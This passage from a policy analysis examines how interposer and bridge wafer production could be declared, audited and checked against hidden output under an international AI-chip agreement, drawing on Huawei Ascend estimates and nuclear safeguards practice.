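An accelerator needs logic dies, some kind of memory and a way to connect them, so inspectors could count any of the three. Logic dies are closest to what an agreement would want to limit, because they do the computing. Every accelerator has them, including Amazon's Trainium, and replacing an interposer with bridges does not change how many it needs. But inspectors would have to count dies that passed testing, because the number of logic wafers is a poor guide to the number of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and that between 40 and 70 percent of such dies work. A wafer holds about 64, so it supplies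 between 13 and 22 B200s. Inspectors would also have to distinguish these wafers from those for phones and other products.

HBM is easier to tell apart from other products, but counting stacks does not directly give the number of accelerators, because different accelerators use different numbers of stacks. The Ascend 910B has four, while the 910C and B200 have eight.

| Item to count | Number in one B200 | Main difficulty | Accelerators a count would miss |
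|---|---|---|---|
| Interposers and bridges | About ten bridges (assumed) | Bridge sizes and the number per package | Trainium |
| Logic dies | Two | Separating them from other advanced chips | None |
| HBM stacks | Eight | Stacks per package vary | Those with other kinds of memory |

Each of the three counts gives a maximum number of accelerators, and production can't exceed the smallest of them. If a company has three million logic dies, four million HBM stacks and enough bridges for a million B200s, it can make only 500,000 B200s, because it will run out of memory first. An interposer or bridge count gives a good estimate only when those parts, or the packaging that uses them, are the scarcest input.

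That was close to true in late 2024 and early 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four largest designers of AI chips used 98 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded, and the four designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent by the end of 2025. These shares are imprecise because the remainder includes unused capacity and customers that Epoch AI does not track, but they are consistent with TSMC's account. TrendForce reports that in August 2026 TSMC's head of advanced packaging, Jun He, said CoWoS capacity was very close to meeting demand and named memory and package substrates as bottlenecks.

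Interposers are also cheap enough to stockpile. At UMC's average price of roughly $2,000 a wafer, a 2,500 mm² interposer costs about $100. Large interposers probably cost more, but the 192 gigabytes of HBM in a B200 cost about $2,900 at Epoch AI's central price. A manufacturer that is unsure how much memory it will receive can afford to order extra interposers. The interposer count would then be well above the number of accelerators, and the manufacturer could use the spares in accelerators later if more memory arrived.

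### Testing the maximum on Huawei's Ascend

Huawei's recent production shows how far these maximums can differ. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, including 653,000 910Cs. They thought that HBM was the limit. They expected SMIC to make enough logic dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, and Huawei also had a stock of dies from TSMC, but some of the dies would have to wait for memory. Elsewhere in the article, they estimated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends with enough HBM.

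If Huawei's suppliers had made enough interposers to match the logic dies, counting interposers would have overstated actual shipments by 46 percent using the lower of these figures and by about 86 percent using the higher. An inspector might reasonably have concluded that Huawei was making well over a million Ascends.

The maximum calculated from memory supply is also less exact than it looks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American export controls. That maximum of 1.6 million assumes no losses. With the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, the same stacks would make 1.3 million.

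The stockpile may also have lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Their shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used about 8 million stacks, if every package worked and nearly all the 2024 accelerators were 910Bs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpile and lost a fifth of its packages, but still calculates that Huawei began 2026 with enough HBM for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory may therefore have limited production in 2025 less than the article claims, although Huawei might have saved some HBM for later.

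Other estimates of Huawei's production differ widely. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to roughly double production of the 910C to 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* adds that the plan called for up to 1.6 million dies across all models. Each 910C contains two main logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 of these accelerators, and counting each die as an accelerator would overstate output by a factor of two.

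An audited interposer count could have helped to choose between the estimates of 300,000 and 653,000. The 910C's two logic dies, of about 665 mm² each, and its eight memory stacks cover about 2,300 mm², so a 2,500 mm² interposer would probably hold them. Huawei's packaging method is not public, and this calculation fails if the company uses bridges. At 20 interposers per wafer, 300,000 accelerators need at least 15,000 wafers and 653,000 need nearly 33,000. Finding only 15,000 wafers and no earlier stock would have ruled out the higher estimate. The lower estimate could still have been right if auditors had found 33,000, because the extra interposers might have been in storage or lost to poor yields.

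The forecasts for 2026 have a different weakness, which is that they disagree on whether Huawei will make more Ascends than in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer Ascends than in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and notes that the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same number.

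| Accelerator in 2026 | Memory | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM from the stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues were about right on Chinese HBM, since Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with domestic HBM is close to the lower end of their range. Some of the difference comes from foreign HBM, but half of Huawei's output comes from the 950PR, which apparently avoids the shortage by using slower, more plentiful memory. The 750,000 figure is a production target reported by Tom's Hardware, so actual output may be lower. Epoch AI infers the type of memory from the accelerator's specifications and a purported photograph.

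Inspectors who treated HBM as the scarcest input would have set Huawei's maximum for 2026 at about 750,000 accelerators, half of Epoch AI's estimate. An interposer count might have done better, depending on how Huawei connects the dies in the 950PR, which has no HBM. The chip appears to have two logic dies with smaller input and output dies beside them. If Huawei connects them with an interposer or bridges, a declaration covering interposers and bridges would include the 950PR. If the connections run through polymer wiring or the package substrate, only a count of logic dies would include it.

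## How could interposer wafer starts be declared and audited?

A foundry could declare each month how many interposer and bridge wafers it started, shipped, scrapped and kept in stock. Inspectors could then compare those figures with the factory's machine logs, the wafers themselves and the records of the companies that received them. Nuclear inspectors have checked accounts in much the same way for half a century. Wafers are easier to count than most nuclear material because each one is a separate object with its own number. Counting them precisely enough is the hard part, because on a large production line an error of 1 percent could hide several thousand accelerators a month.

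### What a foundry would declare

A foundry should declare its interposer wafer starts by site, line and product, even if the parties only want a total, because this gives inspectors many separate figures to test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example from missile treaties. If Russia declares how many intercontinental missiles it keeps at each base, a visit to a single base can prove the declaration false, whereas the other side would have to know about many bases to show an error in a national total.

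| Entry | What the foundry reports each month | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and lines | Floor plan, scanners, via-etching and copper-plating machines | Inspectors' own count of the machines |
| Wafer starts | Wafers begun, by product | Purchases of blank wafers, exposure logs |
| Products | Interposer or bridge, its dimensions, complete pieces per wafer | Exposure programs, measured wafers |
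| Mask sets | Number of each mask and the product it prints | Mask makers' deliveries, scanner logs |
| Scrap | Wafers discarded, at which step and why | The scrapped wafers |
| Stock | Wafers in process and finished, at the start and end of the month | Physical count |
| Shipments | Wafer numbers, date, receiving packaging house | The packaging house's receipts |

A foundry like UMC, where interposers are a tiny share of production, should also declare wafer starts for the whole fab. Otherwise it could run extra interposers on a line that the declaration does not cover. For its other products, a wafer count and some evidence of transistor steps would be enough.

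Monthly reports are frequent enough, but quarterly ones probably are not. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to update their registers of AI chip clusters every 90 days. Packaging, assembly and testing take only about eight weeks, so an interposer wafer that disappeared just after one quarterly report could be inside working accelerators before the next. Similarly, according to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually inspects civilian nuclear sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material there into a weapon.

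### An inspection, step by step

Suppose a fab declares that it started 20,000 wafers of a 2,500 mm² interposer in one month. Inspectors would first check whether the fab could have made more. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines can set an upper limit on output. An interposer with four wiring layers needs about ten exposures: one for the through-silicon vias, two for each dual damascene layer and one for the pads. A scanner that exposes 100 wafers an hour without stopping makes 72,000 exposures in a 30-day month, enough for 7,200 interposer wafers. Three scanners could therefore handle 21,600, close to the declared figure. The limit is much less useful in a fab that shares dozens of scanners among many products.

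The inspectors would next take an opening inventory. In a modern fab, wafers travel in lots of up to 25, and an automated system moves each lot between machines in a closed box. Stopping the line for a count would be expensive and could spoil wafers that have to reach the next step within hours. The inspectors could instead choose a moment without warning, have the fab print the location of every box at that moment, and check a random selection of them in person.

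Auditors then compare the lot records with the logs of the scanners and the mask store. Every exposure leaves an entry with the time, mask, exposure program and number of wafers. Starting 20,000 wafers should produce roughly 200,000 scanner passes, spread over several weeks, and the number of wafers exposed should fall from one layer to the next only by the number scrapped in between. To hide 200 wafers, the foundry would have to remove about 2,000 passes from the scanner logs and then alter the records of the etching, plating and polishing machines to match.

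After checking the records, an inspector examines the wafers before the packaging line covers them with chips. The inspector opens the selected boxes, counts the wafers, reads the number marked on each one and measures the repeated pattern under a microscope. The pattern measurement shows whether a lot recorded as interposers contains bridges, or the reverse.

Inspectors need to sample in both directions. Picking entries from the declaration and looking for the wafers will reveal declared wafers that do not exist or do not match their description, but not wafers that the foundry left out. To find those, inspectors have to start from something else, such as a box on the factory floor or an entry in a scanner log, and look for it in the declaration.

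The last step is at the packaging houses, where each shipment from the foundry should match a receipt with the same wafer numbers. Inspectors can then compare the number of interposers received with the amount of memory used. If the foundry shipped 19,200 wafers with 20 interposers each, the packaging houses received 384,000 interposers, which can carry at most 3.07 million HBM stacks at eight per package. If the packaging houses mounted 2.6 million stacks, they assembled 325,000 packages, and the other 59,000 interposers should be defective or in stock. If they mounted 3.3 million, they must have used 412,500 interposers, and about 1,400 wafers came from an undeclared source.

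More memory than the declared interposers need is strong evidence of undeclared ones, but a shortfall doesn't rule them out, because a secret packaging line would use its own memory. Inspectors have to do the calculation separately for each product, because the number of memory stacks varies, and allow for the weeks between a wafer's arrival and its use.

### The material balance

The declared figures also have to agree with each other. A material balance checks that every wafer the fab had or started is still there, has left or has become scrap:

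*D* = (opening stock + starts) − (shipments + scrap + closing stock)

*D* is the number of wafers missing from the account, which nuclear inspectors call material unaccounted for. In the example, the account might look like this:

| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 30,000 |
| Starts | 20,000 |
| Shipments | 19,200 |
| Scrap | 600 |
| Closing stock | 30,200 |
| Missing (*D*) | 0 |

Nuclear plants rarely find exactly zero difference between their recorded and measured material, because they have to weigh and analyse powders and liquids. A fab can count numbered wafers, so even one missing wafer needs an explanation.

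A balance of zero is weak evidence of honesty, because an entry may be false. Scrap is the easiest entry to falsify. If a foundry reported 600 scrapped wafers but sent 200 of them to a secret packaging line, the account would still balance. Those 200 wafers are 1 percent of starts. They would hold interposers for about 3,000 accelerators at 15 per wafer, the standard formula's estimate, or 4,000 at 20 per wafer, the number that fit on a grid. If they were wafers of 100 mm² bridges, they could supply nearly 13,000 accelerators. Since 1,600 H100s would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about a week, one month's false scrap would be more than enough to break it.

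Inspectors can close most of this gap by verifying the foundry's scrap themselves. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken or surplus AI chips as working ones until its technical body has certified their destruction. Under the same rule, a foundry would keep scrapped wafers in stock until inspectors had seen them destroyed. In the example, the foundry would have the small burden of storing 24 boxes a month. Inspectors would have to check the patterns and wafer numbers, because otherwise a foundry could present cheap blank wafers as scrap. Broken wafers are harder to count, but an intact one weighs about 128 grams, so inspectors can roughly estimate the number from the weight of the fragments.

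A foundry could hide even more interposers by overstating how many are defective on the wafers it ships. If 14 percent of the interposers on those wafers are defective and the foundry reports 20 percent, the difference is about 23,000 interposers a month. The parties can avoid this problem by counting every complete interposer as usable, whatever yield the foundry reports. If they negotiate an allowance for defects instead, inspectors will have to check the test results as carefully as the wafers.

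### How many wafers to examine

Inspectors cannot measure 20,000 wafers a month, but a random sample can be much smaller. If a share *f* of the entries is false and an inspector examines *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table shows how many wafers inspectors need to examine for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The third column assumes 20 interposers per wafer.

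| False share | Wafers out of 20,000 | Accelerators | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 200 | 4,000 | 299 |
| 0.4% | 80 | 1,600 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 400 | 2,995 |

The required sample size depends almost entirely on the share of wafers that are falsely declared and hardly at all on the size of the line, so a small sample can catch a large falsification, but catching a small one takes many more wafers. A small team can examine 59 wafers in a day or two, but the smallest violation that matters may involve only 80 wafers. If the foundry spread those 80 over a year's production of 240,000, inspectors would have to examine about 9,000 wafers to have the same chance of finding one.

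Repeated inspections make detection more likely, because a violator has to evade every one. If a foundry falsifies 1 percent of its entries every month and inspectors examine only 59 wafers a month, they have a 45 percent chance of catching it in the first month and a 97 percent chance within six months. By the end of those six months, though, the foundry could have diverted enough interposers for 24,000 accelerators.

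The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every false entry and that the draws are independent, and a real inspection could easily break both assumptions. If the examination catches only half of the false entries, the sample needed to detect 1 percent falsification rises from 299 to 598. The draws would not be independent if a foundry falsified whole lots, as it probably would, because examining 25 wafers from one lot would then reveal little more than examining one. Inspectors should in that case sample lots. The fab in the example starts 800 lots a month, and if eight were false, inspectors would have to open about 250 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

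The IAEA handles a similar problem with two kinds of measurement. Its inspectors measure many containers quickly and roughly, which would reveal a large amount missing from a few, and measure a random sample precisely, which would reveal a little missing from many. It aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials. At a fab, the rough measurement could be a count of boxes and wafers, which is fast and could be automated, and the precise one would be the microscope check.

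### What nuclear safeguards offer

Baker gives several reasons to take this model seriously. The IAEA has inspected declared nuclear facilities under its standard agreements since the 1970s, and no state is known to have attempted to divert enough material for a weapon from one of them. The agency made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million. Auditing interposers would be a much smaller job. Monthly visits to ten fabs would come to 120 inspections a year, plus checks at the packaging houses.

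Some of the agency's methods would work here almost unchanged. At certain plants, operators have to report a delivery as soon as it arrives and then hold it for a set time, during which inspectors may come. A foundry could report each finished shipment and hold it for two days. In the example, this would keep about 1,300 wafers on hold at any time. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of every transfer of AI chips. The same rule would keep about 9,000 wafers on hold if the foundry could give notice only once they were finished.

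Seals and cameras also reduce recounting. If a seal is intact, or a camera shows that nobody has touched a container, the IAEA accepts its earlier count. This method would suit finished interposers, which are cheap enough for companies to stockpile. Cameras would be less useful on the production floor, where they would mostly show machines moving closed boxes.

Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the agency's standard agreements, and inspections did not reveal them in time. Part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to declared ones. The accounts at declared sites could be accurate while the weapons programme went on elsewhere, and an interposer audit could likewise miss production at undeclared sites. The agency's good record at declared sites is also partly untested, since states that wanted to cheat apparently preferred to do so elsewhere.

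The analogy fails in three other ways. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Making interposers leaves no comparable trace, so an inspector who arrives after the wafers have gone may find only ordinary chipmaking equipment. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, while every chipmaker buys blank silicon wafers, so controlling the wafer supply would do little to limit interposers. Finally, a state cannot redesign a bomb to work without uranium or plutonium, but designers have already replaced most large interposers with bridges.

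Baker also points out that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections after they had seen what the weapons could do. Many AI risks are still speculative, which makes it harder to persuade a government to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable factories. But the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the nuclear one, so fewer governments would have to agree.

### How feasible are inspections of fabs?

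The technical obstacles look modest. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories, including inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews, as highly feasible in less than a year. They rate tracking raw materials and components as moderately feasible in one to three years, but doubt whether the materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. That doubt applies even more strongly to interposers.

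These ratings are deliberately optimistic. "High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle, so the ratings are best read as a judgement that auditing a fab needs no new invention. For every rating, they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They made the estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them.

Wasil and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from existing inspections. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit private chemical plants, take a tour, agree on a plan, examine the site and review its records. The organisation sorts chemicals into three schedules by the threat they pose, and its inspections are more intensive for plants that handle the more dangerous ones. An interposer agreement could do the same, with frequent visits to lines that make large interposers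 or bridges for accelerators and occasional visits to lines that make bridges only for server processors.

Wasil and colleagues note that an inspector who finds an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine can tell what kind of chips a plant can make. This suggestion works badly for interposers, which can be made without such a machine.

Watching a foundry's exits would also be harder than watching those of a missile plant. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed about 30 monitors outside the other's missile assembly plants. The monitors had to examine only objects large enough to contain a missile, whereas 200 wafers would fit in eight boxes, each small enough for one person to lift. The two countries later left this monitoring out of the New START treaty, reportedly because it was too expensive and provided too little information.

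Disruption to production is probably the largest cost of an audit. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost the world economy about as much, in proportion, as nuclear inspections do, to within a factor of ten. That estimate assumes inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production, and Baker warns that costs could be much higher if they can't. A full physical inventory at a large nuclear plant can occupy ten inspectors for one to two weeks, usually with the plant shut down. No foundry would willingly accept that every month, so an audit would have to rely mainly on logs and on boxes of wafers already waiting between steps.

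### Protecting trade secrets

Even a foundry that isn't cheating has several things to hide from inspectors. Its machine settings and defect rates are valuable to competitors. Its order book would show how many accelerators Nvidia or AMD plans to sell, months before either company announces anything. Its masks contain customers' designs.

The fear of theft is realistic. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. Investigators found they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC's screens. Interposers use older technology, but TSMC makes them for the same customers as its most advanced chips.

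Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar constraints. Host countries escort them and check their equipment, and some cameras store their pictures only on site. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles under soft covers that hid the warheads' shape. A 1998 IAEA report, which Baker quotes, found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential information since 1970.

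Like the covers, an interposer audit could hide details that inspectors don't need. Inspectors can measure the size of the repeated pattern at low magnification, where the finest wiring is invisible. They need the number of passes in a scanner log but not the exposure dose or focus, and a code number can replace each customer's name.

Limits like these would be more credible if the auditor worked for neither side. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose neutral third-party authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing to overcome the industry's secrecy. They focus mainly on whether someone has tampered with a chip, not on how many chips a factory makes. But their conclusions that no single technique is enough and that the most critical products deserve the strictest checks apply equally well to counting.

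A foundry could use cryptography to commit to its records in advance without revealing them. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, proposes this for the identification numbers of logic chips. The company would compute a short code, called a hash, from its list and publish only the hash. Nobody could work out the list from the hash, but changing a single entry would change the hash, so the company could not alter the list later without detection.

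The proposal arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one remains. The foundry can then show an auditor one record and prove that it belongs to the original list without revealing the others. For 800 lots, the proof takes about ten additional hashes. A foundry could publish one hash a month, wait for the inspectors to choose lots at random, and open only those records. nacicankaya would let TSMC keep the size of each batch secret, but a foundry declaring wafers would have to tell the auditor the number of entries, because the audit is meant to check that number.

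Inspectors can use a hash to check that nobody has changed a record since the hash was published, but not that the record was true or the list complete, so they would still have to look at wafers. The hash would mainly prevent a foundry from adjusting its logs after learning which lots the inspectors had chosen.

Many logic chips also contain a number, stored in tiny fuses, that identifies the lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. An inspector can read this number from a finished circuit board. An interposer has no transistors, so it has no circuit for reading out such a number, and the mark on the wafer's edge is lost when the packaging line saws the wafer up. But if the line records which logic die it placed on which interposer, an inspector can use the die's number to trace the interposer back to its wafer. The inspector could then pick accelerators in a data centre and check whether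 their interposers were declared.

Chipmakers have their own reasons to keep such records. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry's trade association, SEMI, recommends a continuous digital record from raw wafer to finished device, with independent auditing, to help companies investigate faults and detect counterfeits.

### Reporting duties that already exist

The closest existing duty is the US Commerce Department's foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, which followed Huawei's alleged purchases from TSMC through front companies. The rule presumes that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip, which may need an export licence. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the department trusts the chip's designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging house confirms that the finished chip has few enough transistors. Foundries must also report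 some sales to newer customers.

In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind a broader AI chip export rule, issued the same week as the foundry rule, and left the foundry rule in place. But it issued the foundry rule as an interim measure, and one government can change such a rule without asking any other.

The rule shows that a government can make foundries and packaging houses in other countries vouch for what they produce. But it does not cover interposers, which have no transistors to count and are made with older processes. It also applies to individual exports, so it does not provide a count of total wafer starts, and it gives China no information.

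Other records are more general. UMC tells investors how many wafers it ships each quarter, but this sets only a very high upper limit on its interposer output. Interposers that cross a border pass through customs, and Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs data with declared needs. That could help with wafers sent from Singapore or New York to a packaging plant abroad, but not with wafers that are made and packaged within Taiwan or within China.

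Declaring interposer wafers would therefore take new laws. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act in 1998 to make private companies comply with it, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI chips. Legislative approval can be slow. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some new inspection techniques by majority vote, while changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

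Although Taiwan, where most interposers come from, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it allows IAEA inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI chips. China would have to accept it, and the United States could not be the only outside government involved if Beijing were to trust the results.

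## How hard would undeclared interposer production be to hide?

A government that wanted to package 100,000 undeclared accelerators a year would need about 560 wafers a month of large silicon interposers, or about 130 a month of silicon bridges. An ordinary mature fab could make either amount alongside its other products. The fifth claim in the chain, that other parties would notice undeclared output, is therefore weak for interposers on their own. Those parties would be more likely to notice the logic dies and memory that the same accelerators need.

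### How small a hidden programme would be

The figure of 560 wafers assumes that each holds 15 interposers of 2,500 mm², as the standard formula gives. If the fab fitted 20 on each wafer, as a grid allows, it would need 420 wafers. The figure of 130 assumes that a wafer of bridges supplies 64 packages, each with ten 100 mm² bridges. Defects and failed packages would raise all three numbers.

A much smaller programme could still break the draft treaty. The 1,600 accelerators that could reach the treaty's training limit in a week would need either 107 wafers of interposers or 25 wafers of bridges, and 25 wafers fill one box.

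Fabs that can make mature logic chips have an average capacity of 47,000 wafers a month in 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. That equals about 21,000 of the 300 mm wafers used for interposers, which have 2.25 times the area. The table compares the hidden wafers with this average and four other capacities. The SMIC figure comes from 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a news report on the company's results. The figure for SMIC's Beijing fab comes from Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity*, which relays older TrendForce data. The world total comes from SIA (2025), the American industry's trade association.

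| Capacity | 300 mm wafers a month | Share needed for 560 interposer wafers | Share needed for 130 bridge wafers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mature-logic fab | 21,000 | 2.7% | 0.6% | OECD |
| SMIC's B1 fab in Beijing | 52,000 | 1.1% | 0.25% | Evertiq |
| All SMIC fabs | 496,000 | 0.11% | 0.03% | 凤凰网 |
| Mature logic in China | 1.9 million | 0.03% | 0.007% | OECD |
| Mature processes worldwide, 2023 | 3.8 million | 0.015% | 0.003% | SIA |

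The national and world totals are rough. SIA does not state its wafer size, so the table assumes 8-inch equivalents. The OECD overstates the total by counting a fab's whole capacity as mature logic if the fab can make any such chips, but it also thinks its data miss some Chinese capacity. These problems don't change the comparison much, because even if China had only half the capacity shown, the interposer wafers would take up 0.06 percent of it.

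### Extra output on a declared line

Undeclared wafers would be easiest to find if a foundry made them on a line it had already declared. Suppose the fab from the audit example, which declares 20,000 interposer wafers a month, makes another 560. Those wafers would fill about 22 boxes. If inspectors opened boxes at random from the factory floor and checked each wafer against the declaration, they would have to open a little over 100 of the month's 820 or so boxes for a 95 percent chance of finding an undeclared wafer. If the fab instead made 130 extra bridge wafers, they would fill only five boxes, and inspectors would have to open about 360 for the same chance.

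These odds assume that the foundry does not know which boxes the inspectors will choose and cannot move the undeclared ones out of reach. The foundry's engineers also use the machine logs to trace defects, so some of them would probably have to know that the logs were false.

Baker suggests three ways to detect under-reported production of AI chips: instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, and monitoring of everything that leaves the site. Of these, instruments would suit interposers best, because every wafer has to pass through the scanners about ten times.

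Nobody without access to the fab would notice the extra output. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month. Another 560 would add less than half a percent, while published estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 differ by as much as 25,000 wafers a month.

A foundry can also count every wafer honestly and still supply a customer who is breaking the rules. In their 2025 article on Huawei's Ascend, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, in violation of American export controls. CSIS puts the number at more than 2 million. A wafer holds about 80 dies of that size, so 2.9 million would have taken at least 36,000 wafers, more than the hidden interposer programme described above would use in five years.

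TSMC had no need to hide these wafers, because the orders came in other companies' names. A correct total would have included them, but inspectors could not have learned from it where the chips went. A front company could order interposers in the same way and describe them as parts for network switches, some of which also use HBM. To check that description, inspectors would have to follow the wafers to the packaging house and then to the finished product.

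Outside analysts were slow to realise how large the diversion was. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (October 2024), Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala put it at "thousands" of wafers, which they considered a fairly low volume compared with Huawei's production at SMIC. Less than a year later, an estimate in the same newsletter implied tens of thousands.

### A known fab declared for other products

The easiest place to hide interposer production is probably a known fab that supposedly makes something else. The OECD lists 244 fabs that can make mature logic chips. About three-quarters of them also make other kinds of chip, and many can change their mix of products as the market changes. Foundries are currently moving capacity from display drivers and image sensors to power chips, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). Because such changes are routine, a new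 process at a mature fab would not look suspicious in itself.

A fab would also need machines to etch and fill through-silicon vias, but these machines have legitimate uses because HBM contains such vias too. Patel and colleagues reported that the Chinese packaging houses JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to make vias and stack memory dies, and that the memory maker CXMT could still buy advanced via equipment from Japanese suppliers. A via-etching machine in China is therefore weak evidence of interposer production. Inspectors would also need to consider packaging houses, which the OECD leaves out of its database unless they run a wafer fab.

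Fabs in China are busy, so hidden wafers would often displace paying orders, but the lost revenue would be small. TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) gives utilisation rates of 93.7 percent for SMIC and 102.8 percent for Hua Hong, and SMIC's rose to 97.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer that quarter. At that price, 560 wafers of 300 mm would bring in about $1.3 million a month, while SMIC's revenue for the quarter was $3.19 billion. A government could easily cover the loss, even if interposers occupied the equipment for twice as long as the wafers they replaced.

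Existing industry data would not give inspectors a reliable baseline for what each fab makes. SEMI's database usually lists one feature size per fab, according to the OECD, while another database may list four for the same fab. Samsung's foundry business advertises processes from 3 to 180 nm, but SEMI's list for it stops at 28 nm. Neither database shows how a fab divides its capacity among its processes. Inspectors would have to collect this information themselves, most of all in China, where companies disclose least and foundries account for nearly 70 percent of the growth in mature 300 mm capacity.

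#### Two fabs joined by a track

A declaration that covers only some buildings at a site could be almost useless. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers from one to the other, so for production purposes they are effectively a single fab. One makes advanced logic for AI chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The other officially runs only older processes and can import many machines that the first cannot.

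Patel and colleagues clearly believe that the fabs share equipment, but they infer this from the track and do not document any wafer crossing it. Their article also argues for stricter export controls, which gave them a reason to stress loopholes. A treaty would still have to account for the possibility. If only one of the buildings had to declare interposers, a wafer could go next door for a few processing steps, or the neighbouring fab could make interposers from start to finish. The records that inspectors saw at the declared building would be accurate but would leave out the work done next door.

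A track is not even necessary. Patel and colleagues describe an unlisted company, Pengjin, building a cleanroom across the street from a listed maker of advanced logic, and note that a company can have machines delivered to a warehouse and install them anywhere later. They recommend treating all fabs in China as interchangeable. An interposer agreement could apply a milder version of this rule in every country. Each declaration would cover all the connected or neighbouring fabs at a site, whoever owned them, and inspectors could follow a box of wafers into any of them.

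Inspectors would also need the right to visit fabs that declare no interposers. Monthly visits to all 244 mature-logic fabs would come to about 2,900 a year, which is about as many inspections as the IAEA makes at nuclear sites. The parties could reduce this number by visiting many fabs less often, at random, or by concentrating on those with 300 mm wafers and via-etching machines. According to an older TrendForce count, China has 31 fabs for 300 mm wafers, including some under construction. Inspecting a fab that declares no interposers would be easier than inspecting a declared interposer line, because inspectors would not have to count anything. The fab would have to explain even one wafer with copper vias, fine wiring and no transistors.

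### An unknown fab

A secret interposer line could be very small. Processing 560 wafers at ten scanner passes each would take 5,600 passes, or 56 hours on a scanner that handles 100 wafers an hour. Even if stitching doubled the time, one scanner would be idle for most of the month. The line would need a full set of other machines, but only one or two of each. It would be about the size of a research or pilot line. The OECD's database of 1,433 fabs includes 145 such lines.

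Analysts know about most commercial fabs. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 facilities and production lines, including 150 that have not yet begun volume production. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers 424 fabs and lines for 300 mm wafers, including 14 added in the latest quarterly update. These lists depend partly on what companies choose to publish. The OECD found that some databases added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press had reported them. The OECD also thinks China's capacity is higher than its own estimate.

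Baker suggests finding undeclared fabs by using satellites to look for construction, monitoring equipment suppliers' sales, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. A satellite could easily overlook a pilot line inside an existing building. Supplier records would help only if the suppliers cooperated, and Chinese fabs increasingly have domestic suppliers. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has created its own equipment maker, SiCarrier, which had recently raised $2.8 billion.

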